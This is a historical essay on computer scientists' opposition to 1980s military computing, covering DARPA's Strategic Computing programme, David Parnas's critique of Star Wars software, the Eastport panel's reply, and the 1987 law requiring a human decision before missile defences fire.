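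According to *Computing, research, and war* (Beusmans and Wieckert, 1989), the military had been the main supporter of artificial intelligence research since about 1960 but did not connect it to specific products until the 1980s. Before then, a scientist could more easily take the money without thinking about any particular weapon. Now DARPA was tying the research to a vehicle, a cockpit and a ship. This raised difficult questions for CPSR members with anti-war roots, as Finn and DuPont put it. One of them was Terry Winograd, a Stanford computer scientist and later CPSR's president, who refused military funding and wrote about these questions in 1984.

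Refusing military work was easier for people who could work elsewhere, such as at Xerox's research centre. In Boston, High Technology Professionals for Peace helped people find jobs outside defence contracting. Others lost research contracts because they objected.

Beusmans and Wieckert reported that computer science departments did not regard the social and ethical effects of computing as mainstream research, and that people who worked on them struggled to find jobs and win promotion. They had taught an undergraduate course on military computing at the University of California, Irvine, in 1987, with money from an institute on global conflict and the university's teaching funds. One of their students wrote of having to "think seriously about what I am willing and not willing to do". Beusmans and Wieckert did not think that responsible computer scientists had to refuse military support, though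 they considered some people justified in doing so.

Refusals let people act on their principles, but they could hardly stop the programme while so many other researchers wanted to take part.

### What happened to the programme

*Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is a detailed history of the programme. DARPA commissioned it, but withdrew its support before they had finished and never gave them full access to its records. They found that DARPA had spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993, and that the programme "never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised".

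The three military projects had been controversial inside DARPA too. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes a disagreement between Cooper and Robert Kahn, who headed the agency's computing office. Kahn wanted to develop the technology first and thought it foolish to promise particular applications in advance. Cooper believed that politicians would not pay for a "technology base" unless they could see what it would do for a commander in the field. The projects that worried CPSR were therefore partly a way of selling the programme to Congress.

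For political reasons, DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative's applications at about the same time as the research they depended on. The application managers had no authority over the research managers, who could set their own priorities.

Preliminary studies divided the pilot's associate into five expert systems, for planning the mission, monitoring the aircraft, assessing the situation, choosing tactics and communicating with the pilot. In 1986 DARPA awarded $13.2 million to Lockheed for an air combat version and $8.8 million to McDonnell for a ground attack version. Lockheed tested its system in a simulated cockpit in March 1988. The system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, made a new plan when the mission changed and advised the pilot on evasive action, but it took 180 minutes of computing for a 30-minute flight. The engineers had expected this and were counting on faster computers.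 After another successful demonstration in November 1989, the Air Force began work on a version for real aircraft, but by about 1991 it was clear that the project would not succeed.

DARPA divided battle management into several projects. Roland and Shiman's history covers one for the carrier USS Carl Vinson, another for the Pacific Fleet's command centre ashore and an Army version for land battles. Some of the language technology progressed well. By 1986 the research company BBN had a system with a vocabulary of about 4,500 words ready to test in the Navy's project, and by 1987 a Carnegie Mellon program could recognise 1,000 spoken words in real time with over 90% accuracy.

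Martin Marietta was the main contractor for the land vehicle, while Carnegie Mellon ran its own test vehicle, NavLab. A section of Roland and Shiman's chapter on the vehicle is titled "The Tyranny of the Demonstration", which recalls Stefik's worry about overscheduling.

Roland and Shiman argue that the programme failed because its layers never connected. The chips were supposed to work in the new machines, the machines to run the intelligent software, and the software to serve the military projects. When this did not happen, DARPA's managers dropped the weak parts and reorganised the strong ones under the name "high performance computing". They gave up machine intelligence as a goal and aimed instead to solve a set of "grand challenges".

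Management was unstable throughout. Cooper and Kahn, who had launched the programme, both left in 1985, and DARPA had seven directors, one of them acting, between 1983 and 1993. John Alic noted in *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003) that the programme's goals had changed repeatedly and that after about 1990 it had disappeared into a government-wide initiative for supercomputers and networks. He thought it misleading to call the programme a failure, because there is no simple way to measure such a mixture of research and development. A reviewer wrote in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* (Times Higher Education, 2004) that most people did consider it a failure.

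These accounts explain the programme's end without reference to its critics. DARPA continued the programme for years after the *Bulletin* article, and the Air Force was still expanding its part in 1989. Technical shortfalls and management changes are enough to explain what followed, and there is no good evidence that CPSR's arguments persuaded anyone in charge to stop.

The outcome supports the critics' doubts about artificial intelligence better than it supports their warning about danger. They had said that the field habitually promised too much, and in this case it did. The pilot's associate was too slow in 1988, but the critics had mainly predicted that such systems would act wrongly in situations nobody had foreseen. Only use in real combat could have tested that prediction fully. DARPA gave up on machine intelligence because it had not worked well enough, so the decision did not commit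 the agency to keeping people in charge if a later attempt succeeded.

The programme left DARPA nervous about publicity. In 1995 Howard Frank, the new head of its computing office, decided to stop sponsoring Roland and Shiman's history. He thought a favourable book would look like a whitewash and that the agency's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it. Roland attributed this caution to the controversy the programme had helped bring on the agency.

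## Software for missile defence, from the 1969 protest to Star Wars

DARPA gave defence against nuclear missiles as its extreme example of a battle too fast for people to manage. Computer scientists had argued about missile defence since 1969, when some opposed an earlier system. Others repeated their reasons in 1985 to a much larger audience.

### The protest of 1969

In 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, announced Sentinel, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system that would shoot down incoming warheads. It was meant partly to provide a thin defence of the whole country against China, which officials expected to have nuclear missiles soon, according to *Stopping Sentinel* (2019). The Pentagon decided to put several of the 15 planned bases in large metropolitan areas, and people there objected. Daniel Fink, one of the officials responsible, later said that he "just didn't foresee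 the outcry of the cities". In 1969 President Nixon replaced Sentinel with Safeguard, which would protect only sites the United States needed for retaliation.

In a letter printed by a trade magazine in July 1969, Daniel McCracken, an author of programming textbooks, asked other computer professionals to help him oppose the anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system. He called further deployment a pointless escalation of the arms race and a diversion of money from more urgent problems, but he said he was no pacifist and did not favour unilateral disarmament. His professional objection was that the computer system would be too complex to do its job. He argued that nobody could know what manoeuvres an attacker would use or test the system under operating conditions. He compared it to an airline reservation system that had run for five years on invented data and then had to serve its first 20 real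 customers without a mistake, in seven seconds and with no warning. He saw little point in building an ABM system that was less than 90% effective.

McCracken planned a public statement with as many signatures as possible, and the group that formed around him called itself Computer Professionals Against the ABM. He wanted to concentrate on the computers because other people were already dealing with the rest. This was prudent, because it was harder to accuse a programmer of speaking outside his field if he said that a program would not work. In the same issue of the magazine, readers were arguing about a proposed committee on the social effects of computing. One, a computer professional for twelve years, complained that colleagues were using the profession's prestige to promote their personal views, and another suspected left-wing infiltration.

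J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who had run the computing office of the Pentagon's research agency, also criticised the plan in 1969. In his essay "Underestimates and Overexpectations", he warned that planners tended to underestimate the difficulty of large military software and expect too much of it.

A senator had told McCracken that 49 members of the Senate opposed the ABM and 47 supported it. In August the Senate let Safeguard go ahead after the vice-president broke a tie. Three years later the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which allowed each country two sites with up to 100 launchers per site. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. Lakoff and York (1989), in *A Shield in Space?*, give two reasons for the treaty. Leaders on both sides recognised that nobody had the technology for an effective defence, and they thought that limiting defences would reduce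 the incentive to build more offensive missiles. Doubts about software fit the first reason, but the programmers were adding to a case that others had already made. McNamara had said in 1967 that no foreseeable system could provide an impenetrable shield.

Rebecca Slayton's *Arguments that Count* (2013) compares how physicists and computer scientists judged missile defence from 1949 onwards. Reviewing the book, Cimbala (2014) notes in *Review Essay (No. 21)* that both professions were divided internally on the subject. According to another review, in Physics World, the arguments about computing prevailed for many years, but officials at first disregarded them when missile defence returned in the 1980s.

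### What Reagan's shield had to do

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or Star Wars. Lakoff and York write that he made the decision without consulting his cabinet or the Defense and State Departments, and that he repeatedly said he wanted to protect people, not only missile silos. York was the former weapons laboratory director who had warned in 1969 of a "preprogrammed President".

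The planners divided a missile's flight into three phases, each with its own sensors and weapons. The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), a report to the director of SDI, describes them for lay readers. In the boost phase, which lasts several minutes, a missile is large and fragile, and its exhaust makes it easy to see. It then releases a carrier, or "bus", which sends about ten warheads, and possibly many decoys, on slightly different paths. These coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. When they re-enter the atmosphere, the air separates the heavy warheads from the light decoys, but the defence may have as little as 40 seconds left.

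Hitting missiles in the boost phase would be most efficient, since one hit destroys ten warheads. But the weapons would have to be in orbit, and most would be over the wrong part of the Earth. A weapon with a range of 2,000 kilometres would cover about 2.5% of the Earth's surface, so if the Soviet Union launched all its missiles from one place, only about that share of the weapons could reach them during boost. For a launch area of 1,000 by 2,000 kilometres, the share would be about 10%.

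Much of the work would therefore be left to the later phases, when there would be many more objects to follow. The battle management software would have to track them all, separate warheads from decoys, assign a weapon to each target, control the firing and check whether each shot had succeeded. Planners in the 1980s imagined tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys.

Critics had begun to question this software before anyone resigned over it. In June 1985, Jacky published an article in The Atlantic that he believes was the first in a popular magazine to explain that computing would be a serious problem for SDI.

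### Parnas's resignation

The SDI office had appointed a panel to work out how computers could support battle management. One member was David Parnas, a software engineer at the University of Victoria in Canada who had spent more than eight years on real-time software for military aircraft. He resigned on 28 June 1985, giving up a consulting job that paid $1,000 a day, and sent the office eight short essays explaining why nobody could build software for SDI that deserved trust. Two journals published the essays in full later that year. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) wrote that he had never objected to defence work and that his conclusions came from the peculiarities of this project.

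He began with the difference between software and other engineering. A slightly heavier lorry bends a bridge slightly more. Engineers can describe this behaviour with continuous functions, in which a small change in input always causes a correspondingly small change in output, so they can test a few cases and trust the ones in between. Software lacks this continuity, and a program can work for one value and fail completely for the next. Computer hardware lacks it too, but consists of many copies of a few small circuits, which engineers can test exhaustively. Programs contain little repetition and have vastly more possible states.

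Programmers rely on trial and error. According to Parnas, they spend at least as much time testing and correcting a program as writing it, and companies release it when the rate at which they find new errors falls to a level managers will accept. Users then find more errors and learn to avoid them. Parnas argued that SDI would rule out each part of this process.

The programmers would not know what targets their software had to handle. Software that controls weapons relies on assumptions about its targets, such as how they move and how they appear to a sensor. Programmers use these assumptions to decide how often to take readings and how to filter out noise. The Soviet Union would design the missiles and decoys, keep their details secret and perhaps change some of those details on the day of the attack. Parnas expected this lack of information to cause "subtle but fatal errors".

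The attacker would also try to jam or destroy parts of the defence, so no one would know which parts would still be working. Parnas had seen software keep working through equipment failures only when the likely failures were known from experience, individual failures were rare and independent of each other, the system had spare capacity, and it could miss a deadline without lasting harm. SDI met none of these conditions. Its programs would have to finish their calculations within strict time limits, although nobody could say in advance how heavy the load would be or how many computers would share it.

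Testing could not make up for this ignorance, because a realistic test would require a realistic Soviet attack. Even minor changes to an aircraft's software are tested on the ground and in flight, in conditions where crews can closely imitate battle, and bugs still appear in combat. Programmers can then repair them. The Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter, and Parnas mentioned debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. A nuclear attack, however, would be over before a programmer had understood the problem.

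He concluded that nobody could ever "believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". The software might conceivably work the first time it was used, but no president could know that beforehand, and a president who did not trust the shield could not give up the nuclear weapons it was supposed to replace.

### Why better methods would not help

Some of Parnas's colleagues hoped that a new technique would solve the problem, but Parnas had worked on such techniques himself. In 1977 the Navy had asked him to rewrite one of its real-time programs using methods that academics recommended, so that it could compare the two versions. He expected this to take two to four years, but it was still unfinished in 1985. He had learned that good methods reduce errors without eliminating them, and that they work best for people who have built something similar before, which nobody had done in the case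 of SDI. He wrote that he could not do the job even with unlimited resources, and that he did not expect 20 years of research to change this.

Parnas distinguished two meanings of artificial intelligence. One is using computers to solve any problem that previously required human intelligence. He had seen excellent work of this kind, but each program relied on a careful study of one problem, and he found no general technique he could borrow. The other is rule-based programming, as in the expert systems that DARPA favoured. Parnas called this approach dangerous because the rules that people give are inconsistent and incomplete. Programmers add a new rule whenever they meet a case that the old ones do not cover, until nobody can predict what the program will do. He also argued that SDI needed skills that no expert had, and asked whether anyone could look at objects in flight and reliably tell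 a warhead from a decoy.

In automatic programming, people would write a specification and the computer would produce the program. Parnas remembered a paper from the 1940s that used the term for a machine that punched the right holes in paper tape. Since then, he wrote, the term had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than was then available. People also make mistakes in specifications, and for SDI they lacked the information to write one they could trust.

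Parnas raised the same objection to mathematical proof. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that did well-defined mathematical tasks. Long proofs that only their authors have read are unreliable too. He knew of one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it had relied on extremely unrealistic assumptions. Like Brian Cantwell Smith, who was writing about warning systems that summer, Parnas also pointed out a greater difficulty than size: the specification itself might be wrong, and in the case of SDI an adversary would be working to make it wrong.

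John McCarthy disagreed. In notes titled *Computing for SDI* (1985), he wrote that he did not know about the sensors or the weapons, but that no law of computer science made even the most complex programs impossible to verify. Parnas had not claimed there was such a law, and his argument would hold even if someone invented a perfect verifier, because the verifier would still need a correct description of an attack that nobody had seen.

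### The Eastport panel's reply

The remaining panel members, chaired by Danny Cohen of the University of Southern California, met for 17 days that summer and called themselves the Eastport Study Group. They concluded that the hardware and software for battle management were "within the capabilities" of technologies that could be developed within several years, but they called battle management the most important problem in strategic defence.

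The Eastport Study Group agreed with Parnas about much of what contractors had proposed. An earlier official study, the Fletcher Report, had described an idealised design in which every sensor and weapon had access to all relevant information, including a central file tracking every object. The report had warned against treating this design as a blueprint, but the contractors copied it anyway. They designed the sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as less than 5% of the cost. The group judged these designs probably infeasible because they needed excessively sophisticated software that nobody could test adequately.

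The panel proposed designing the whole system so that its software could be simpler. The weapons and sensors would be organised like an army, in small battle groups that sent summaries upwards and received general orders. Each group would track and attack the targets in its own area. Two groups might sometimes shoot at the same warhead, but the panel found that tight coordination to prevent this improved performance by only about 20%. Buying more weapons could therefore make up for the lack of tight coordination, which was the most difficult part of the software.

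Cohen's panel contrasted this with a bank, whose computers must agree on every transaction because one lost payment makes the accounts wrong. A missile defence can tolerate some disagreement between its parts. The panel wanted tight coordination only for central command authority and for combining the readings of sensors in the same area.

The panel argued that loose coordination would also make the system testable. Nobody had ever tested the American nuclear arsenal as a whole, but planners trusted it. If a type of missile had hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, they assumed about the same proportion would in a war, because one missile's failure does not usually cause another's. If battle groups were equally independent, engineers could test a few and infer how all of them would perform. The panel also proposed feeding simulated attacks to the system in orbit and having separate teams devise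 them.

This was a serious reply, but it depends on the failures being independent. Suppose a defence has 100 battle groups, each with a 5% chance of failing in an attack. On average, 95 will work. If they fail independently, the chance that even half fail is negligible. But if they all run the same program, and the 5% is the chance that a new Soviet decoy will confuse it, there is a 5% chance that all 100 will fail together. Testing one group would not show which situation applies. The comparison with offensive missiles has a similar weakness, because those missiles' targets mostly stay where they are and do not try to deceive them.

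The Eastport Study Group saw part of this danger. It recommended different designs at several levels, so that one error would not occur everywhere, and it wanted research on whether separate teams of programmers make the same mistakes. It accepted that the software would contain errors and looked for ways to tolerate them. A program might, for example, include a margin of error when it reported 600 missile launches. If the margin was 4, commanders would know that several sensors agreed, but if it was 400, they would know not to rely on the count. The panel warned officials not to expect a "magic bullet" and shared Parnas's view that artificial intelligence, automatic programming and proving programs correct would not be enough.

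The two sides also assumed different aims for the defence. Parnas judged the software by Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete. The panel expected the first deployments only to make Soviet planners less certain of success, and hoped that a later system, from 2000 to 2010, would deny them any reasonable assurance of success. A defence that stopped half the warheads might meet the panel's early goal, but the rest would still destroy American cities.

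The panel said that the central command would make the highest-level decisions about firing, and that better sensors might give people more time to think. But it added that a purely defensive force might not need as much human control as offensive missiles. None of the proposed weapons in space could damage anything on the ground. This reasonably answered fears that an error would directly kill people, though the Soviet Union might still have interpreted a sudden burst of firing in orbit as the start of a war.

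### The debate at MIT

In October 1985 CPSR sponsored a debate at MIT on whether the computing requirements of Star Wars could be met. Parnas and Weizenbaum argued that they could not, while Cohen and Charles Seitz, a computer designer at the California Institute of Technology who had edited much of the Eastport report, argued that they could. In *"Star Wars" Revisited*, Bowyer (2002) turned the recordings into a course for engineering students and summarised the main speeches.

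Michael Dertouzos, the moderator, began by explaining the task, and some of the audience laughed when he mentioned that planners expected the system to keep "a consistent distributed database" of missile tracks. Computers that are far apart cannot all hold identical, up-to-date information when the data change constantly and the links between them may fail.

Parnas's standard for trusting the software was the confidence people have that their car will start when they turn the key. Cohen cited the space shuttle, which flew even though it depended on large, complex software. Parnas replied that NASA can delay a launch until the last second, but the president cannot ask the Soviet Union to delay a nuclear war. Seitz argued that hierarchies are natural and well understood, suit both the flow of information and the physical layout of the system, and divide the software into modules, which are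 easier to make reliable.

In Bowyer's deliberately simplified version, Parnas said "We can't test it" and Seitz answered "We can build it". Bowyer thought that Parnas's technical argument was essentially correct and that Seitz had not refuted it. He judged the two speeches fairly but gave too little credit to the Eastport report, which proposed testing the system by testing its parts. The report's weak point was that results from the parts might not hold for the whole system against an opponent who had studied it.

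CPSR and Parnas were allies at MIT, but they objected to different things. Finn and DuPont quote a 1987 CPSR training packet for speakers that described SDI as "an armed early warning system" that would respond instantly to an attack. CPSR's members worried that such a system would fire when it should not. Many also opposed the military's influence on their field, and Weizenbaum held that computers should not make some decisions at all. Parnas's essays are mainly about the opposite failure, in which the system does not stop a real attack. He said in the essays that he had nothing to add on politics, although at MIT he suggested that SDI would weaken the country.

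Parnas's argument therefore gives little direct support to the human-authority norm. He argued that unreliable software was a reason not to build the system, whoever was in charge of it. Even if a general had to approve every shot, the software would still have to find the warheads among the decoys, and it would fail in the same way. Someone who accepted all eight essays could consistently favour automatic weapons whose targets were well understood and whose designers could test them.

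### The scientists' boycott

In 1985, scientists at Cornell and the University of Illinois organised a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money. By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments. The campaign was mainly the work of physicists, and it went further than most computer scientists had gone over DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative. *Discursive Choices*, a paper on the boycott, examines how its supporters crossed the boundary between science and politics. It notes that Reagan's vision had become a greatly enlarged research programme rather than a working weapon, which helps to explain why refusing research money seemed a suitable protest.

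Parnas had addressed the same temptation in his last essay. Colleagues had told him privately that the software could not be built, but that the project should continue because it might fund good research. He asked whether that was honest when the public was paying in the hope of a shield. He also argued that the money would be badly spent. In his experience, the Defense Department's research managers were seldom successful researchers or system builders, and they relied on advice from people they knew. He wrote that every member of his own panel stood to profit if SDI continued, and that none had built real battle management software.

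The pledge showed that doubts about SDI reached far beyond a few activists, and made it harder for officials to present the program as the choice of American scientists. It could not stop the work, much of which went to industry. Contractors had already finished ten studies of possible designs in 1985.

### The 1988 assessment

When Congress funded the government for fiscal year 1986, it ordered its own study of SDI's feasibility and specifically requested an analysis of the software. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) was the public version of that study. Parnas and Seitz sat on the study's advisory panel, as did Richard Garwin, who had debated launch on warning with Borning. The Defense Department cleared everything for release except three chapters on how an enemy might defeat the system. The office complained that withholding them stifled debate without keeping anything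 from potential enemies.

By then the SDI office planned to build the defence in three phases. The first, which it hoped to deploy in the mid to late 1990s, would only reduce Soviet planners' confidence in the outcome of an attack. The goal of the third was to eliminate the threat of nuclear missiles. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the first phase might destroy between a few and "a modest fraction" of the attacking warheads, depending partly on Soviet countermeasures.

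The Office of Technology Assessment came close to Parnas's view of the software. It judged that there was "a significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. By "significant" it meant large enough to take seriously, not necessarily more likely than not. It defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of 90% or more of expected performance, so a system designed to stop 5,000 warheads would fail catastrophically if it stopped 500 or fewer. The office based its judgment on experience with large systems such as the long-distance telephone network, which had become highly dependable only after long use and many corrections.

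*Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, defended SDI against this finding. It objected that the critics had no actual system to evaluate and assumed one huge centralised program. Some estimates of its length ran to 100 million lines of code, twice as many as in the long-distance telephone system. The Pentagon had meanwhile adopted the Eastport group's decentralised approach. A newer proposal, Brilliant Pebbles, would decentralise the system further by using thousands of small satellites to find and ram missiles largely on their own. Each would carry a computer as powerful as a Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the 1970s.

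The Heritage Foundation also thought that simulation could replace battle experience, since a computer processes simulated and real data in the same way. That reason is correct, and it makes simulation a good way to find errors in how a program handles foreseen attacks. But people design the simulated attacks, and they cannot include a Soviet trick they have not thought of.

Brilliant Pebbles also showed that making software more reliable could conflict with keeping people in charge. Interceptors that needed few instructions would depend less on a central program and on radio links that an enemy could jam, but they would also make more decisions on their own. The foundation answered that a person should order the battle to begin and the machines would then fight it. Since the boost phase lasted only four or five minutes, critics doubted that anyone would have time to give that order properly.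 Congress had already required a human decision in a 1987 law.

### How much the critique changed SDI

Congress increased SDI's funding after Parnas resigned, from about $1.4 billion for 1985 to more than $3.5 billion for 1988. This was much less than Reagan requested, and in 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment noted that the programme had received only a fraction of what the Fletcher Commission had thought necessary for judging feasibility. Members of Congress were cautious partly because of the software, but they also worried about the cost, the ABM Treaty, the unproven lasers and how easily the Soviet Union might destroy satellites. How much the software critics reduced spending, if at all, cannot be determined.

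Their effect on the technical plans is easier to see. When the SDI office received the Eastport report, it agreed that battle management might be the "long pole in the tent", the part that would delay everything else. Parnas cannot take all the credit, because the Fletcher Report had already warned against leaving the software until last when he joined the panel. Cimbala quotes Slayton's finding that software had been the dominant computing challenge since the Defense Department's first studies of Star Wars. The review in Physics World, however, dates the Reagan administration's attention to the problem from Parnas's resignation. These accounts can both be true if the Pentagon's specialists knew about the problem from the start and Parnas made it difficult for their superiors to ignore. The timing of Congress's request for a software study fits this explanation.

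SDI's goals also shrank for other reasons. Lakoff and York argued in 1989 that Reagan had bypassed the officials, legislators and allies who normally sustain a large military programme, so it became vulnerable as his popularity declined and his term neared its end. The Soviet Union then collapsed, and planners turned to defences against much smaller attacks. Some of SDI's supporters say its cost to the Soviet Union helped cause the collapse. If so, the programme had a political benefit outside the scope of Parnas's argument, even if its software would never have worked.

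### Which of Parnas's premises still hold

By 2002 the planners' main concern was a handful of missiles from a small hostile state, or an accidental launch by Russia or China. Bowyer found that students who accepted Parnas's argument about the Soviet threat often thought that a defence against this smaller threat might work. He suggested that they were imagining a large margin of safety. Engineers could plan several interceptors for each warhead and tolerate some failures, but nobody could imagine affording that against tens of thousands of warheads, and extra interceptors do not help if the software sends them all after decoys.

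In early tests over 15 years, the United States tried 20 times to destroy a target by direct impact and succeeded six times. None of those targets used decoys or other countermeasures. Nira Schwartz, an engineer who had worked for the contractor TRW, alleged that the company had exaggerated how well its software could tell warheads from decoys. A team that examined the claim found the programs "well designed", provided that the Pentagon had the right information about the enemy's warheads and decoys. Bowyer pointed out that this dependence on correct information was the weakness Parnas had described in 1985.

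The government began deploying interceptors in Alaska and California in 2004. Cimbala quotes Slayton's judgment that modern defences face fewer missiles than SDI would have, but "greater informational complexity", because the threats vary more and can come from more places. In *Buggy Software and Missile Defense*, Halpern (2005) observed that the demand for perfect software had been one of the main arguments against missile defence since the 1980s, and called it "straightforward and even plausible".

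In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger defence, which the government soon named Golden Dome. It is meant to stop attacks by major powers as well as smaller states, and the order included interceptors in orbit that would hit missiles during their boost phase. Golden Dome would therefore face the kind of opponent Parnas had in mind, with many missiles and the means to develop new decoys. Like SDI, it would also have to coordinate weapons in space within minutes. Its designers have advantages that SDI lacked, including far faster computers, cheaper satellites and decades of experience with intercept tests. That experience weakens Parnas's claim that nobody had built anything similar, though no country has yet fought off a large nuclear attack.

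His account of programming methods has aged the most. In 2009 researchers in Australia proved that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, met its specification. AI systems can now write large programs from descriptions in ordinary language, as well as formal proofs that a separate program checks step by step. These advances answer two of his complaints, that proofs were limited to tiny programs and that nobody could trust a long proof that only its author had read. AI can also invent far more simulated attacks than a team of people could.

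Programmers still don't know what the enemy's decoys will look like. An AI system can prove that a program correctly follows a rule for recognising warheads, but the program will still mistake a decoy for a warhead if the attacker has built the decoy to satisfy that rule. A system that learns the difference from examples needs examples of the decoys the attacker will use. There is also still no realistic test, since only a real attack would show how the whole defence performs against an opponent trying to defeat it.

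Parnas assumed that people would have to find and fix a fault, which would take far longer than the battle. This is now less certain, because an AI system might diagnose a failure and rewrite the software within minutes, perhaps in time for the later phases of an attack. But nobody would have time to check the diagnosis or test the new code before the system sent it to weapons in the middle of a nuclear war.

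## The 1987 law requiring a human decision to fire missile defences

On 4 December 1987, while the campaigns were still under way, a version of the human-authority norm became American law. Section 224 of that year's defence authorisation act (Public Law 100-180), a single sentence, bars federal agencies from planning, funding or otherwise supporting the development of command systems that would let a strategic defence open fire on ballistic missiles in the boost or post-boost phase "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". An edition of the U.S. Code's *Title 10*, which collects federal laws on the armed forces, gives the full wording under the heading "SDI architecture to require human decision making".

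### What the sentence covers

The ban applies to every federal agency, whereas a neighbouring section on foreign contracts restricts only the Defense Department's money. From the planning stage onward, it covers any command system that "would permit" the defence to start firing without a human decision, so engineers could not build an automatic mode even if they promised to leave it switched off.

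The ban covers the boost phase and the post-boost phase, in which the missile's "bus" releases its warheads. It does not cover the warheads' later flight through space and the atmosphere. The text gives no reason for this limit. Critics had concentrated on the early phases, where the weapons would be in orbit and the time seemed too short for people to make the decision. But a defence near the ground would also have very little time, and section 224 allows it to fire without a human decision.

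The law limits the human role further by banning only systems that could "initiate" fire without a person. Once someone has decided to open fire, computers may choose the targets, assign the weapons and keep firing without another human decision. The Heritage Foundation favoured the same arrangement in 1989.

"Affirmative" means that a person must approve the firing, so a system that fires unless an officer stops it would break the law. But the text does not specify when the person must approve it. On a strict reading, the decision must start the firing, so someone has to make it after the sensors report an attack. On a looser reading, a commander could switch the system to automatic during a crisis and count that as the decision, even if the first shot came three days later. The looser reading would defeat most of the law's purpose, since a computer alone would then judge whether an attack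 had begun.

Congress did not define "an appropriate level of authority" either. The phrase could mean the president, a general or a duty officer. Clifford Johnson had argued in court that the Constitution gives such decisions to the president personally, but section 224 does not require the president to make them.

The law's largest omission is retaliatory missiles. An agency could have designed a computer to launch Minuteman missiles on warning without breaching section 224, although other rules reserved that decision for the president. Johnson's second suit was still in the courts when the act passed. His complaints covered only retaliatory missiles, while section 224 covered only missile defences, and no court ever ruled on the missiles he had sued over. Congress had also regulated the less dangerous of the two decisions, since an interceptor fired by mistake might start a war, but a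 nuclear missile would destroy its target first.

### Where the amendment came from

*People in the 'star wars' cockpit*, a January 1988 report in The Christian Science Monitor, called the provision a "little-noticed amendment". Congressional aides knew it as the "PTL" amendment, for "people that launch". The report attributed it to critics' long-standing claim that a missile defence would have to react so fast that computers would control it without human reason, but did not name those critics or the amendment's sponsor. General James Abrahamson, the head of SDI, wrote to Dale Bumpers, a Democratic senator from Arkansas, about the amendment. Bumpers was therefore probably interested in it, but the letter does not establish that he proposed it.

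The evidence that computing professionals influenced the amendment is circumstantial. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman had made the argument about speed in 1984, and CPSR had sponsored the MIT debate on SDI's software in 1985. But senators had other sources for the same worry, including DARPA's plan and the hearing at which Joseph Biden challenged the agency's director. CPSR's guidelines ruled out lobbying for particular bills, though its members could have advised congressional staff informally.

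The amendment was closer to CPSR's fear that the defence would start shooting when there was no attack than to David Parnas's critique of the software. His critique applied whether a person or a computer gave the order to fire, so the amendment did not follow from it.

### Twenty-eight seconds to decide

The newspaper also reported a timeline from the SDI programme, in which orbiting interceptors would launch about 58 seconds after the attacking missiles began rising from their silos. American sensors would register the attack only after about 30 seconds, which left the commander 28 seconds to decide whether to switch the defence on.

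The interceptors' flight time is the main reason the decision must be made so quickly. If the boost phase lasts *B* seconds, an interceptor needs *F* seconds to reach its target and the sensors need *S* seconds to notice the launch, people and computers together have at most *B* − *F* − *S* seconds to recognise the attack, decide and assign the weapons. The Christian Science Monitor gave five minutes as the longest boost phase and two minutes as the shortest interceptor flight. With 30 seconds for detection, the most favourable case leaves 300 − 120 − 30 = 150 seconds. If the missiles burned for only three minutes, 30 seconds would remain, close to what the SDI timeline allowed. Lasers would reduce *F* almost to zero and add about two minutes, but the Soviet Union could shorten the available time by building missiles that burned out faster.

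During the false alarm of 3 June 1980, false missiles appeared on the screens in Omaha, and more appeared 18 seconds later. A commander whose 28 seconds began with the first missiles would have had ten seconds left at that point. The officers on duty that night took minutes to conclude that the warning was false.

Pentagon officials replied that a complete surprise was very unlikely, because the commander would usually have days or weeks of warning from rising political tension or troop movements. A commander who expects to make a decision can make it faster, but after a week of expecting an attack is also readier to believe in one, as Borning had argued about launch on warning. Officials added that in a period of tension the president might delegate the decision to the defence's military commander. In peacetime politicians might have to approve it, though SDI researchers were not sure how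 they could do so in time.

People could also gain time by deciding earlier, on weaker evidence. In 1982 High Frontier, a private group that promoted missile defence, proposed a similar shield and called for firing its interceptors before the Soviet missiles had left the ground, when there would be no launch to detect. This would have satisfied section 224, since a person would have given the order.

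### The Pentagon's acceptance

Abrahamson wrote to Bumpers that the amendment did not conflict with the Pentagon's plans and that "man will make the final engagement decision." He expected the defence to lose very little in the boost phase if the decision came 40 to 100 seconds after the Soviet launch. If the sensors needed 30 seconds, the commander would have 10 to 70 seconds to decide. The upper figure is well past the 58 seconds on the SDI timeline, so either the planners had more time than the timeline showed or Abrahamson was being optimistic.

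If the Pentagon already meant to keep a person in charge of opening fire, the law probably changed little at first. Its loose wording made it easy to accept, because officials could comply by having a commander of their choosing give one general order to begin, and still automate everything after that. A report on battle management, written for the SDI organisation by the Armed Forces Communications and Electronics Association, described this kind of automation. It concluded that no team of officers could run the many parts of the battle, because there would be too much information and too little time. People would make some of the decisions about which weapon to use in the first version, but computers would later make those as well.

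The law could still matter in the longer run. A general's assurance binds nobody after he leaves, but his successors would need an act of Congress to repeal section 224. They might well have wanted to repeal it. Within about two years SDI's supporters were promoting the Brilliant Pebbles interceptors, and a fully automatic version would have been simpler because it did not depend on a signal from the ground. Opponents of such a version could cite the law, which was firmer than a letter.

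Abrahamson's letter is also modest evidence of a norm, since he evidently thought he should assure a senator that a person would decide. But he had to give up almost nothing to comply, so the letter cannot show how strongly the Pentagon would have held to the principle if doing so had made the defence much less effective.

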